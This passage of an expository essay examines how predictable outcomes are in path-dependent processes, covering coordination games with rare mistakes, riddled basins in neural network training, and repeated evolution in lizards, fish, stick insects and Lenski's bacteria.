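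These findings count against David's claim about quality, but they leave his claim about history mostly intact. Dvorak's layout didn't exist in the 1890s, so its merits can't explain why QWERTY beat the Ideal keyboard. If several layouts are about equally good, quality can't determine which one wins, which leaves more room for accidents. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, examined the layout's origins using probability theory and electronic search experiments, and concluded that the evidence strongly supports David and Arthur on path dependence.

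Nobody can rerun the keyboard market from 1873 to count how often QWERTY wins, the way biologists can rerun evolution from identical populations of bacteria. Hossain and Morgan's experiment allows repeated runs, and it suggests that a clear difference in quality can make the winner predictable even when adoption is self-reinforcing. It provides much less evidence about contests between options of nearly equal quality.

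### A coordination game with mistakes

Every ball stays in Pólya's urn, so early events never lose their influence. In other processes, later chance events can undo a settled state. Game theorists have studied this using *coordination games*, in which people do well by making the same choice as others.

Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 4, and if both choose B, each gets 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both matching outcomes are *Nash equilibria*, meaning neither player would gain by being the only one to switch.

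Now let a large population play this game repeatedly, with each person choosing whatever would have done best against everyone's choices in the previous round. If a share p of the population chose A, then A earns 4p on average and B earns

3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

A is therefore the better choice only if p is above 2/3. Without mistakes, a population that starts above 2/3 goes to all-A and stays there, and one that starts below goes to all-B.

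*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) adds a small chance, in every round, that a player departs from the rule. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) studies players who respond to an incomplete picture of past play and occasionally make mistakes. Mistakes allow the population to leave either equilibrium, but just over one third of players must err at once to leave all-A, compared with just over two thirds to leave all-B. If mistakes are rare and independent, leaving all-B is far less likely than leaving all-A, so in the long run the population spends nearly all its time at all-B, even though everyone would earn twice as much at all-A.

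Suppose ten players each make a mistake one time in 20. The group leaves all-A if at least four players make mistakes in the same round, which happens about once in 970 rounds. Leaving all-B takes at least seven, which happens about once in 12 million rounds. Over a very long run, B is the better choice in more than 99.99% of rounds, whichever equilibrium the group started in.

An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if the long-run share of time spent there does not vanish as the chance of a mistake goes to zero. In this game, only all-B is stochastically stable. B is also the *risk-dominant* choice, meaning it does better against an opponent who is equally likely to play either option (B earns 2.5 on average and A earns 2). In two-player games with two options and the same payoffs for both players, the risk-dominant option is always the one with the larger basin of attraction. We can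 therefore predict the long-run outcome from the payoffs alone if mistakes are equally likely everywhere.

### How long the long run is

The waiting time grows enormously with the size of the population. With 100 players and the same 5% error rate, leaving all-A requires 34 simultaneous mistakes. At one round per second, the average wait would be about 250 billion years. Over any realistic period, the forecast "all-B in the long run" is therefore useless, and it is better to predict that the population stays where it started.

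In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) agrees that history largely determines play in large populations where everyone meets everyone. But he finds that evolutionary forces can determine the outcome within a reasonable time if people interact with only a few neighbours.

Suppose the 100 players stand in a circle and each responds only to the two people beside them. A player with one A neighbour and one B neighbour earns 2 on average from A and 2.5 from B, and so chooses B. Two adjacent mistakes in an all-A circle are now enough for B to spread. The two players stay at B because each has the other as a neighbour, their outer neighbours switch in the next round, and B spreads by one person on each side per round. With a 5% error rate, such a pair appears within about five rounds on average, and B can take over the circle in about a minute instead of 250 billion years.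 A small group of A players in an all-B circle shrinks, because the players at its edges switch back to B.

The pattern of contact can also reverse the selection. In *Local Conventions*, players choose their neighbourhood as well as how to play. There the efficient choice, A in our example, survives because people who play A can move to where others play A and so avoid the zero payoff that made A risky.

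### Which mistakes people make

The assumption that mistakes are equally likely in every state is harder to defend. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, point out that economists often interpret these mistakes as experiments, and people surely experiment less when they are already doing well. In our game, players at all-A earn the highest possible payoff and have little reason to try anything else.

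If the ten players' error rate stays at 5% when B is the better choice but falls to 0.1% when A is, the population spends about 99.7% of its time at all-A. Leaving all-A still takes four simultaneous mistakes and leaving all-B seven, but the four are now much less likely than the seven.

The original prediction still holds in the limit if the two error rates shrink towards zero in a fixed proportion. B eventually wins again, because leaving all-A takes three fewer mistakes than leaving all-B, and at low enough error rates this outweighs any constant factor. In this example, B regains the lead once the higher rate falls below about 0.65%. For A to win in the limit, the error rate near all-A must shrink faster than the rate near all-B. Suppose the rate is ε near all-B and εᵃ near all-A. In a large population of N players, the probability of leaving all-A is then roughly ε to the power aN/3,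 compared with ε to the power 2N/3 for leaving all-B, so A wins if a is greater than 2.

Bergin and Lipman prove a much more general result. Without mistakes, the process can have many long-run distributions, including any division of probability between all-A and all-B. Under a few mild conditions on how mistakes affect play, some choice of small, state-dependent error rates brings the long-run distribution as close as we like to any one of these. So adding rare mistakes doesn't by itself narrow down the end state. Narrowing it down takes assumptions about how error rates differ between states, which a forecaster needs to justify with a model of why people err.

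Bergin and Lipman cite one such model, by Lawrence Blume, in which the error rate in a state drops quickly as the population revisits it, as it might if people stop experimenting once they have enough experience. The states that the population happens to visit often early on then become very hard to leave, so several long-run outcomes are possible again, and early history affects which one occurs.

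## A small neural network whose outcomes cannot be forecast in practice

In the urn and the coordination game, chance events made the end state hard to predict. A process with no randomness can be just as hard to predict if a tiny error in measuring its starting state can change where it ends. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) found that systems with several attractors commonly have this problem, called *final-state sensitivity*. *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) describes an extreme case in a neural network with only four parameters.

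### How much a better measurement helps

Suppose we know a start only up to an error of size ε, and let f(ε) be the chance that an error of that size changes the end state. For small errors, f typically follows a power law,

f(ε) ≈ C·ε^φ,

where C is a constant and φ is the *uncertainty exponent*. To halve f, we have to measure the start 2^(1/φ) times more precisely.

In dx/dt = x − x³, the boundary between the two basins is the single point 0. If we draw starts uniformly between −1 and 1, an error of 0.01 can change the end state only for starts between −0.01 and 0.01, which are 1% of the total. An error of 0.005 can change it for only 0.5%. Halving the error halves f, so φ = 1. φ is also 1 for any *smooth* boundary, such as an ordinary curve in a plane.

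A *fractal* boundary, like the driven pendulum's, is so intricate that more starts lie close to it than to a smooth one. Wagemakers explains that φ equals the dimension of the space of starts minus that of the boundary. A smooth curve in a plane has dimension 1, so φ = 2 − 1 = 1. Grebogi and colleagues measured a boundary of dimension 1.8 in one two-variable system. There φ = 0.2, so halving f takes 2⁵ = 32 times more precision. In *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons*, Lamb and Le (2025) found a fractal boundary in a four-variable model of two connected nerve cells, even though neither cell is chaotic by itself.

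With an ordinary fractal boundary, almost every start has some distance within which all other starts reach the same end state. A basin is *riddled* if, within any distance of any of its starts, however small, a positive share of starts lead elsewhere. A riddled basin can still fill a large part of the space, so a random start may well fall in it. The set it leads to is an attractor under Milnor's definition but not under Krakovská and colleagues', because some starts arbitrarily close to that set lead elsewhere.

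In a riddled basin, φ is zero or close to it, so extra precision hardly helps. But φ measures only how quickly f falls, and f could stay near 1% in one system and near 50% in another. Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán (2022), in *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy*, capture this difference with a measure called *basin entropy*. They divide the starts into small boxes, calculate −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ for each box, where pᵢ is the share of its starts that reach end state i, and average over all the boxes.

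Two of their riddled examples each have an exponent of 0 and two end states, but the basin entropy is about 0.4 in one and about log 2, or 0.69, in the other. If every box had the same mix, 0.4 would mean a split of roughly 86% to 14%, so guessing the more common end state would usually be right. At 0.69, the highest possible value for two end states, the split is even and a guess is right only half the time.

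### Four planes that training cannot leave

Ly and Gong's small network takes one number x and passes it through two hidden units. Its output is

½v₁ tanh(√2 u₁x) + ½v₂ tanh(√2 u₂x),

where tanh is an S-shaped function with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The four parameters are u₁, v₁, u₂ and v₂. Ly and Gong fit the network to eight random data points by gradient descent on the squared error. They use all eight points at every step, so the start determines everything that follows.

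If the two units start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so training never leaves the plane that these states form in the four-dimensional space. The states in which one unit's weights are the negatives of the other's form a second such plane. The states in which both weights of one unit are zero form two more, one for each unit. The gradient for u₁ is proportional to v₁, and the gradient for v₁ vanishes when u₁ = 0, so a unit with two zero weights never changes.

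A random start almost never lies exactly on one of these planes, but training often approaches one. In this network, it mainly approaches either the plane of identical weights or the plane of opposite weights. With a large *learning rate* (another name for the step size), the weights can also grow without limit, which Ly and Gong treat as a further end state.

### How the holes arise

At a learning rate of 2.7, the weights of a network in the plane of identical weights never settle. They keep moving on a *chaotic attractor*, a bounded set on which nearby trajectories separate exponentially, so the end state here is the attractor rather than a single set of weights.

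According to a theorem that Ly and Gong apply, a basin is riddled if the process meets four conditions:

- A chaotic attractor lies within a plane, or a similar subspace, that the process cannot leave.
- On average, trajectories near the attractor move closer to the plane.
- The attractor contains some exceptional repeating trajectories whose neighbours move away from the plane.
- There is at least one other attractor elsewhere.

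A trajectory that starts close to an exceptional one can move away to the other plane or to infinity. The chaotic motion eventually brings other trajectories close to the exceptional ones too, so the starting points of trajectories that eventually leave are scattered arbitrarily close to every part of the attractor and form the holes in its basin.

Ly and Gong checked the conditions using *Lyapunov exponents*, the average exponential rates at which small distances grow or shrink. An earlier version of their paper, which used a learning rate of 2.5, reports a largest exponent of 0.156 within the plane, so small distances there grow by about 17% per step. Of the two exponents for movement away from the plane, the one closer to zero is −0.065, so a small distance from the plane shrinks by about 6% per step on average. But that distance grew over 25.3% of 32-step stretches and 0.8% of 512-step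 stretches. Ly and Gong infer from these periods of growth that the exceptional trajectories exist, because researchers can find such trajectories explicitly in only a few systems.

In the run at 2.5, the weights suddenly diverged to infinity after about 94,000 steps on the apparent attractor. A finite simulation can't always distinguish a true attractor from a very long transient.

### What an exponent of 0.08 means

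To measure φ, Ly and Gong trained pairs of networks from starts that differed by random errors of up to ε in each parameter, and counted how often the two networks reached different end states. They found φ ≈ 0.080. Halving f then takes

2^(1/0.080) ≈ 5,800

times more precision, compared with twice the precision when φ = 1. Improving the measurement from three decimal places to sixteen, roughly the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, would reduce f by a factor of only about 11.

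The earlier version of the paper reported φ = 0.0126, at which halving f takes about 10²⁴ times more precision. The figure of 5,800 is therefore specific to one set-up, though with either exponent, measuring more precisely barely helps. Ly and Gong compare their earlier value with 0.0175 for a riddled physical system, so riddling doesn't require an exponent of exactly zero.

Ly and Gong also argue that the end state is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can predict it correctly for all starts, even if we ignore a set of starts with zero volume. This claim applies to training that uses exact real numbers and goes on forever. For a run of fixed length on a deterministic computer, we can always find the outcome by running an identical copy, but we have no reliable way to predict it without doing the training.

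### The learning rate determines whether the basins are riddled

The outcome of the same four-parameter network is much easier to forecast when it is trained with a smaller learning rate. Ly and Gong found no riddling at a learning rate of 0.1, a mixture of solid and riddled regions at 1, and fully riddled basins at 2.7. At 3, the chaotic motion was only temporary, and starting points that diverged to infinity were scattered among those that had not yet diverged.

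Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove that large steps can also make a two-parameter model unpredictable. The model multiplies its parameters u and v to fit a target. If the target is 1, the loss is ½(uv − 1)² and every point on the curve uv = 1 is an exact solution. With small steps, u² − v² stays nearly constant, so it identifies where on the curve a run ends, much as the conserved products did in the diagonal linear networks. With large steps, u² − v² no longer stays nearly constant.

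When the parameters start at (2, 2), Liang and Montúfar's formula gives a critical step size of 2/3. At that size, the parameters jump back and forth between (2, 2) and (−2, −2) forever. For almost every start, steps smaller than its critical size lead to an exact solution and larger ones don't. But close to the critical size, we can't predict which solution a run will reach. Any region around a start on the edge of convergence, no matter how small, contains starts that lead to solutions with very different values of u² + v², and each range of values has a positive chance of being reached.

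Adding a small penalty on large weights leaves only two best solutions, but it makes the boundary between starts that converge and starts that don't fractal. Liang and Montúfar estimate the boundary's dimension as 1.249. In the two-parameter model this gives φ ≈ 0.75, so halving f takes only about 2.5 times the precision. With small enough steps, almost every run goes to the closer of the two solutions. Large steps can therefore make gradient descent sensitive to its start without producing riddled basins.

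### Half a million larger networks

Ly and Gong also trained about 500,000 larger networks. Their main example is VGG-12, a 12-layer image classifier that they cut down to 12,036 parameters. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, with half of the training labels deliberately wrong. Training used random batches, but every run received the same batches in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting parameters.

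The researchers identified each end state by which hidden units had shrunk to almost nothing after 30 passes through the data. Across a grid of 255 × 255 starts, they counted 1,772 end states. They then drew starts from smaller and smaller regions around one reference network. The chance that two starts led to different end states stayed almost constant as the region shrank by ten orders of magnitude. The fitted exponent relating this chance to the region's size was 0.000 ± 0.002, both on ordinary processors, where the calculations are exactly repeatable, and on graphics processors, where they may not be.

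Even the smallest change the computer could represent affected which end state the network reached. When Ly and Gong flipped the least significant bit of a single parameter of the reference network, 60.7% of the resulting networks reached one particular end state. If we pick two of these networks at random, the chance that exactly one reaches that state is 2 × 0.607 × 0.393, or about 48%.

The wrong labels were used partly to shorten the experiments, since they made the task harder and the hidden units vanish sooner. The effect doesn't require them, because the same design trained on correct labels gave an exponent of −0.003 ± 0.007. Ly and Gong also tested versions of VGG-12 with other activation functions or extra parameters, residual networks (which add shortcuts between layers) and the language model BERT.

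The learning rate mattered in these networks too. At a rate of 0.1, VGG-12 trained on noisy labels was hard to reproduce, and it also performed best on average at that rate. Ly and Gong therefore conjecture a trade-off between performance and reproducibility. But they didn't find it when they trained VGG-12 on correct labels, so it may not be general.

### Are the larger networks riddled?

Ly and Gong are right to call the behaviour of the larger networks only "riddling-like". They tested each of the theorem's conditions in the four-parameter network, though one only indirectly. The same analysis is infeasible for the attractors of a network with thousands of parameters, so the evidence there consists of known features of deep networks, pictures of the basins and the near-zero exponents.

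A near-zero exponent over ten orders of magnitude doesn't prove that a basin is riddled, because a riddled basin must be riddled at every scale, however small. Ordinary chaos during training could produce the same measurements. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so with batches of 128, 30 passes take about 14,000 steps. If a small difference between two runs doubled every 100 steps, it would grow by ten orders of magnitude in about 3,300 steps. All the errors that Ly and Gong tested would then have time to grow large, even if the basins had solid interiors at some much finer scale.

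Some of the evidence favours riddling over this alternative. Ly and Gong still see holes when they magnify the region close to the subspace that attracts the weights, where an ordinary basin would be solid. They also point out that networks stay somewhat sensitive to small disturbances late in training, when chaos from the early steps should matter less. But 30 passes may not be enough for a run to settle, and Ly and Gong expect some networks to change end states with further training.

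It makes little difference to a forecaster whether the basins are truly riddled or only look riddled down to the smallest change a computer can represent. The distinction matters more for the claim that prediction has a fundamental limit, because that claim depends on what happens at scales no experiment can reach.

### Different parameters and different behaviour

In the four-parameter network, reversing the signs of u₂ and v₂ leaves the output unchanged but turns identical units into opposite ones. The two competing planes therefore contain the same functions. If positive and negative starting weights are equally likely, the two planes are equally likely end states, and knowing which one a run reached would not help us predict the function the trained network computes.

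Some of VGG-12's 1,772 end states could also compute the same function and differ only in the order of their hidden units.

Ly and Gong compared the networks' behaviour directly by measuring *churn*, the share of test inputs on which two trained networks give different answers. For VGG-12 with noisy labels, churn averaged 2.9% and barely fell as the starting points became closer, with an exponent of 0.00 ± 0.01. With correct labels, it averaged 3.5%, with an exponent of 0.02 ± 0.01 over six orders of magnitude, then dropped suddenly to zero when the differences became too small for the computer's arithmetic. Reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 cut churn to about 0.4%. Tiny differences in the starting point therefore change these networks' answers, but only on a small share of inputs.

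For VGG-12, we can predict how many digits a typical network will get right much more reliably than which ones. On the main grid of starts, test accuracy averaged 97.6%, give or take half a percentage point, excluding networks whose weights all shrank towards zero, which did no better than chance.

BERT varied much more. Ly and Gong further trained a pretrained BERT model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. At a learning rate close to the best one, churn averaged 27% and did not fall as the starting differences shrank by ten orders of magnitude. At a learning rate 500 times smaller, it averaged 0.1%. There are only two possible answers, so whenever two networks disagree, one of them is wrong. A churn of 27% therefore implies an average error rate of at least 13.5%.

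## Repeated evolution in the wild: lizards, sticklebacks and other fish

Ly and Gong could train half a million networks and count how many reached each end state. The history of life on Earth has happened only once, so biologists can't count its outcomes this way. Instead, they look for separate populations that faced similar environments and check whether they evolved similar traits.

### Replaying the tape of life

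In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed a thought experiment he called replaying life's tape. He claimed that if the history of life were rewound by, say, 600 million years and run again, the result would be totally different. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) explains that Gould based his argument on the animals of the Cambrian period, around 500 million years ago. They had a wide variety of body plans, only a few of which survive today, and Gould saw no obvious superiority in the survivors. He therefore compared mass extinctions to lotteries. If a Cambrian animal called *Pikaia* had died out, there might be no vertebrates.

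Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, used much of the same evidence as Gould to argue the opposite. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* (Tobler, Greenway and Kelley, 2026) summarises his argument that the Earth offers a finite set of niches, or ways of making a living, and that the problems these pose have a finite number of engineering solutions. Conway Morris compares evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls to the ocean. In terms of attractors, he expects a few with large basins rather than the many with small basins that Gould expects.

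The philosopher John Beatty separates two kinds of contingency that Gould's claim combines. The first is *unpredictability*, in which populations that start from the same state can end differently because different mutations arise, or the same ones arise in a different order. The second is *causal dependence*, in which the outcome depends on an earlier state, so populations with different histories can end differently even in the same environment. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty also objects to reading Gould's thought experiment as a claim only about slight differences in starting conditions.

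Either kind can occur without the other. In dx/dt = x − x³, the end state depends on the start but not on chance. If we toss a coin once and leave it where it lands, the result is unpredictable but doesn't depend on which face was up a week earlier. Pólya's urn has both kinds, because its final share of red depends on the chance draws and on how many balls it starts with.

Isolating unpredictability requires identical starting populations. Biologists can set these up with bacteria in the laboratory, but wild populations always differ somewhat at the start. If wild populations still evolve the same trait, neither kind of contingency can have mattered much for that trait. If they don't, the reason could be chance, their different histories, or an unnoticed difference between their environments.

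### Counting the failures

Supporters of Conway Morris's view have collected long lists of convergences. Orgogozo cites at least 49 animal lineages that independently evolved light-detecting organs, and 13 Australian marsupials with placental counterparts elsewhere, such as the wolf, the anteater and the flying squirrel.

These lists leave out the cases that don't fit. Orgogozo points out that biologists tend to pick striking examples of convergence first and then look for an environmental feature that the species share. For example, white fur and feathers in snowy places look like camouflage, but the snow flea also lives on snow and is dark. The catalogues of genes behind repeated evolution also omit cases in which researchers tested a likely gene and found that it wasn't involved. Jonathan Losos, who studies lizard evolution, says in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that convergence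 and its absence are both common, and that collecting more examples of each isn't useful. He wants to know why convergence happens in some cases and not others.

Some matches also occur by chance. Suppose two islands each have 30 species, and each species falls at random into one of ten equally likely body types. The chance that an island lacks a given type is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so nearly every type will turn up on both islands even without natural selection. A fair test therefore has to include the species without a match and compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance.

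### Lizards on four islands

The best-known test of this kind uses anoles, small lizards that began colonising Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico about 40 million years ago, according to UC Davis' *Lizards show evolution's predictability*. These four islands, the largest of the Greater Antilles, have similar climates and plants. Anoles on each island evolved into several *ecomorphs*, body types each associated with a particular part of the habitat. *Patterns, Mechanisms and Genetics of Speciation in Reptiles and Amphibians* lists six: crown-giant, trunk-crown, trunk, trunk-ground, grass-bush and twig.

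Twig anoles have short legs, a gripping tail and a lichen-like pattern on the back, and they creep slowly along thin branches. Yong (2013), in *Lookalike Lizards and the Predictability of Evolution*, reports that they are not closely related, and that Cuba's twig anoles evolved their form independently of those on the other islands. If this body type had evolved once and then spread by sea, all twig anoles would be each other's closest relatives.

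*Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (Mahler, Ingram and colleagues, 2013) tested whether such matches are more common than chance would produce. The researchers measured 100 of the 119 species, including those with no obvious counterpart. Losos, a co-author, describes their two tests in *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013), a post on Anole Annals, a blog for anole researchers. In the first test, they compared traits such as limb length, head length and the number of scales on the toe pads to find each species' closest match on another island. The average difference between a species and its closest match was much smaller than in simulations of evolution by chance.

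The second test fits an *adaptive landscape*, in which each peak is a favoured combination of body measurements. (The peaks of a fitness landscape, by contrast, are genotypes.) The underlying model is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. For a single trait x, it is

dx = α(θ − x)dt + σ dW,

where θ is the trait's value at the peak, α is the strength of the pull towards it, and σ dW is random change. Without the random term, every lineage would settle at θ, whatever its starting value. With it, lineages hover around θ.

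Anole Annals' *World Congress Of Herpetology 7* (2012) explains how the fitting method, called SURFACE, uses the family tree and the measurements to estimate how many peaks there are and which lineages belong to each. It first adds peaks to branches of the tree one at a time, as long as the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty for the extra parameters. It then tries giving separate branches the same peak, and keeps each merger that improves the overall score. Lineages that independently reached the same peak count as convergent.

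SURFACE found many peaks for the anoles, and close to half were convergent. Simulations without built-in convergence rarely produced as much convergence. The method doesn't use the ecomorph labels, so the result can't come from researchers having already grouped similar-looking lizards together. But the method infers the peaks from the bodies that evolved and doesn't measure which bodies survive best, so the result is stronger evidence that the lizards evolved similar bodies than that natural selection caused the similarity.

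### What did not recur

Only Cuba and Hispaniola have all six ecomorphs. Jamaica has no grass-bush or trunk anoles, and Puerto Rico has no trunk anoles. Some forms evolved on only one island, such as Cuba's snail-eating anoles, which look like chameleons, and Hispaniola's *Anolis barbouri*, which lives in leaf litter. Yong notes that such forms are most common on the larger islands, which have a wider range of habitats. Mahler and colleagues likewise conclude that the available area affects whether lineages reach new adaptive peaks. A small island can therefore lack an ecomorph even if the peak for it exists there.

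*A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data* used a different measure and also found the weakest convergence in trunk anoles, the only one of the six ecomorphs in which convergence was not significant.

*The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards* grouped nearly all anoles by body shape, including those of the American mainland. It found that convergence was not unusually common among either island or mainland species, and it found little evidence that convergence was more frequent on islands. This makes it less clear that islands are especially likely to produce repeated outcomes, though it doesn't directly contradict Mahler and colleagues, who compared four island faunas with one another.

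Islands with the same ecomorphs can differ in how many species each ecomorph contains. Losos, Glor and colleagues report in *Adaptation, Speciation, and Convergence* that one ecomorph group on an island can contain as many as 14 ecologically similar species. Someone who knew only Cuba's anoles could have predicted that Hispaniola would have twig anoles, but not how many species of them.

Whether Gould was wrong about anoles also depends on the level of description. Commenting on Losos's post, Kevin de Queiroz argued that Gould would have denied that the same species would evolve again, but might have accepted that the same ecomorphs would. Mahler replied that Gould applied his argument to mammals and predatory birds from the same era as the anoles, and would probably have expected less matching than is found on the islands.

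### Sticklebacks and variants that already existed

The threespine stickleback is a small fish with a row of bony plates along each side. Sea sticklebacks have colonised fresh water many times, and their descendants have repeatedly lost most of the plates. *Towards a unified framework to study causality in Earth–life systems* (Dolby, 2021) cites work that traced the repeated losses to changes in the same genes. The main gene is *Eda*, and the variant that reduces the plates was already present in the sea population, where it is rare, before the fish entered fresh water.

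Biologists call such variation *standing variation* because the population has it before the environment changes. It makes evolution more repeatable because the useful variant already exists and usually starts with many copies, so it is less likely to be lost by chance. If carriers of a variant leave 10% more offspring, a single new copy has about an 18% chance of surviving in a large population. If 20 copies arrive with the first colonists, the chance that at least one leaves lasting descendants is about 98%. Orgogozo cites laboratory experiments with yeast and fruit flies that also found evolution to be more repeatable from standing variation than from new mutations.

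The repeated loss of plates is quite different evidence from the twig anoles, because selection in the freshwater populations favoured copies of the same inherited variant. Some biologists would call this *parallelism* and reserve "convergence" for similar traits with different genetic causes. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) uses "convergence" for both because the boundary is so hard to draw. The loss of plates is hardly contingent in Beatty's first sense, since new freshwater populations can be expected to lose them, but it is still contingent in his second, since they do so only because their ancestors happened to carry the variant.

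Sticklebacks have also repeatedly lost their pelvic spines, and here new mutations played a larger part. Orgogozo describes a survey of 13 populations with a reduced pelvis, nine of which had deletions in the same short region of DNA. This region switches on the gene *Pitx1* in the developing pelvis. The deletions began and ended at different points, so they had arisen separately. The affected region would therefore have been much easier to predict than the exact deletion.

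### Fish in toxic springs

Tobler and colleagues asked, as Losos had, why some lineages converge more than others. They studied fish of the guppy family that had colonised springs rich in hydrogen sulfide, a gas that poisons most animals by stopping their cells from using oxygen. Their 118 gill samples came from ten spring lineages and ten related lineages in nearby ordinary water.

Tobler and colleagues compared ten spring lineages in all 45 possible pairs. For each pair, they used an extended version of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model to test 11,390 genes for shifts in activity away from the level in the ordinary-water fish. The number of shifted genes, which they took as the pair's degree of convergence, ranged from 0 to 412. The most consistent genes shifted in up to 38 of the 45 pairs, and several of these genes help break down sulfide.

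They then tested whether this number depended on how closely related the fish were or on how similar the two springs were, judged by five measurements of the water and 19 of the climate. Pairs from more similar springs had converged more, with an estimated effect of environmental distance of −0.34 (95% interval −0.51 to −0.17). The estimated effect of evolutionary distance was 0.13, with an interval that included zero (−0.22 to 0.44). Related fish did not tend to live in similar springs, which made it easier to tell the two effects apart.

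Differences between the springs may therefore explain much of what looks like chance in a simple comparison of "toxic" and "non-toxic" water. Tobler and colleagues cite a similar result for sticklebacks in neighbouring lakes and streams, where the degree of convergence varied with habitat structure, food and parasites.

I would not lean too heavily on the 45 pairs, however.

The fish come from only ten lineages in seven springs. The largest environmental contrast is between the Mexican springs and those in Florida and the Dominican Republic, so some other difference between those regions could explain part of the pattern. The fish were also caught in the wild, so some shifts may be direct reactions to sulfide during the animal's life, though earlier work on one of the species suggests that inherited differences matter more.

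It is surprising that relatedness had no effect. In a wider review, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) conclude that evolution is often surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, and that different outcomes become more likely the longer lineages have evolved separately. Close relatives tend to share both standing genetic variation and the way their genes work together. Tobler and colleagues suggest that sulfide may be a special case because it attacks very old biochemical pathways that all these fish share. Even distant relatives therefore had nearly the same starting point in the pathways that matter most here.

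The agreement is also weaker at the level of DNA. Three of the species live in the same spring and have very similar shifts in gene activity, but genome comparisons found little sign that the same DNA regions had changed.

### A forecast tested on stick insects

These studies all explain outcomes that had already happened. Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing a forecast in *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild*. They followed ten separate populations of the stick insect *Timema cristinae*, which has one generation a year, for at least a decade each, using data that span 30 years.

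The insects live mainly on two shrubs. A plain green form is hard to see on the broad leaves of *Ceanothus*, and a form with a white stripe is hard to see on the needle-like leaves of *Adenostoma*. The rarer form also has an advantage, probably because birds learn to look for the common one. This *negative frequency-dependent selection* pushes the share of striped insects back towards an equilibrium, as in the urn where we add a ball of the opposite colour to the one drawn.

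In all ten populations, the striped share tended to fall after it rose and rise after it fell. The equilibrium differed from place to place, but the relative abundance of the two shrubs explained 93% of that variation. The time series alone is weaker evidence for selection than it may seem, because a share that varied randomly around a fixed average would also tend to fall after a high year.

In a field experiment, Nosil and colleagues placed insects on *Adenostoma* bushes in groups that ranged from 5% to 95% striped, and later counted how many of each form they recaptured. The more common the striped form was, the worse it survived relative to the green one. They used these survival rates to calculate an equilibrium of 75% striped. The average on *Adenostoma* in the wild was 70%.

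The size of the yearly swings is harder to predict. At its measured strength, frequency-dependent selection should make the swings die out, but they have continued. Simulations that added random drift still produced changes smaller than those observed, so gene flow or some other source of selection must keep disturbing the populations.

The forecast also doesn't carry over to a related species. *Timema podura*, which separated from *T. cristinae* millions of years ago, lives on the same two kinds of shrub, but on *Adenostoma* it evolved a grey or brown form instead of a striped one. When Nosil and colleagues released striped and dark *T. cristinae* on *Adenostoma*, the striped ones survived better. *T. podura* also lacks at least one large DNA rearrangement that is associated with the stripe in *T. cristinae*. Perhaps the mutations needed for a stripe never became established in *T. podura*,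 which would make its colour a result of contingency. But the two species live hundreds of kilometres apart in different kinds of vegetation, and nobody has tested whether a stripe would be better camouflage where *T. podura* lives.

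## Twelve populations of bacteria evolving in parallel

Biologists can restart evolution in bacteria from the same ancestor and watch it again, which they can't do for the colours of *T. podura*. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, from one ancestral strain. According to *Simulating the host niche*, his long-term evolution experiment has run for over 80,000 generations.

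### One ancestor and twelve flasks

Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, describes the routine. Each day, a researcher moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings, so they go through about 2,400 generations a year. Every 500 generations, the lab freezes a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria survive, so researchers can later compare them with their descendants or restart evolution from that point.

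The ancestral strain reproduces only by dividing, and no bacteria pass between flasks. All twelve populations started genetically identical, apart from a harmless marker in six of them. The experiment therefore isolates unpredictability, the first of Beatty's two kinds of contingency.

To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with the ancestor and let them compete. *Relative fitness* is the ratio of their growth rates in the mixture, so a value of 1.08 means the evolved bacteria grew 8% faster than the ancestor.

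### Same genes, different mutations

All twelve populations gained fitness along similar curves, quickly at first and then more slowly, and all evolved larger cells. In *Repeatability of Evolution*, a page on the experiment's website, Lenski writes that he would have guessed smaller cells, because they have more surface area relative to their volume and food was scarce. An outcome can evidently be very repeatable without being easy to predict from theory.

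Three genes had mutations in all twelve populations, while most of the 4,000 or so genes kept their original sequence in most or all of them. If each population had 100 mutations scattered at random over 4,000 genes, the expected number of genes hit in all twelve would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so chance can't explain the overlap. But the exact mutation within a shared gene almost always differed between populations.

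Sometimes even the gene is too fine a level for describing what the populations have in common. After 20,000 generations, the lab measured gene activity in two of the populations and found that they resembled each other more than either resembled the ancestor. The researchers traced much of this change to a mutation in *spoT*, a gene that influences the activity of many others, and then found *spoT* mutations in eight of the twelve populations. But one of the two populations they had first measured had no *spoT* mutation, so some other mutation must have had much the same effect there.

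The populations are much less alike in traits they don't need in the flasks. After 2,000 generations, their performance on maltose varied at least ten times as much as their performance on glucose, even though maltose is two glucose units joined together. Some populations later lost the ability to grow on maltose, through mutations that also made them resistant to a virus they had never encountered.

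These populations haven't settled either, though their results agree a good deal with one another. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* cites an analysis in which fitness kept rising for 50,000 generations without converging to a maximum.

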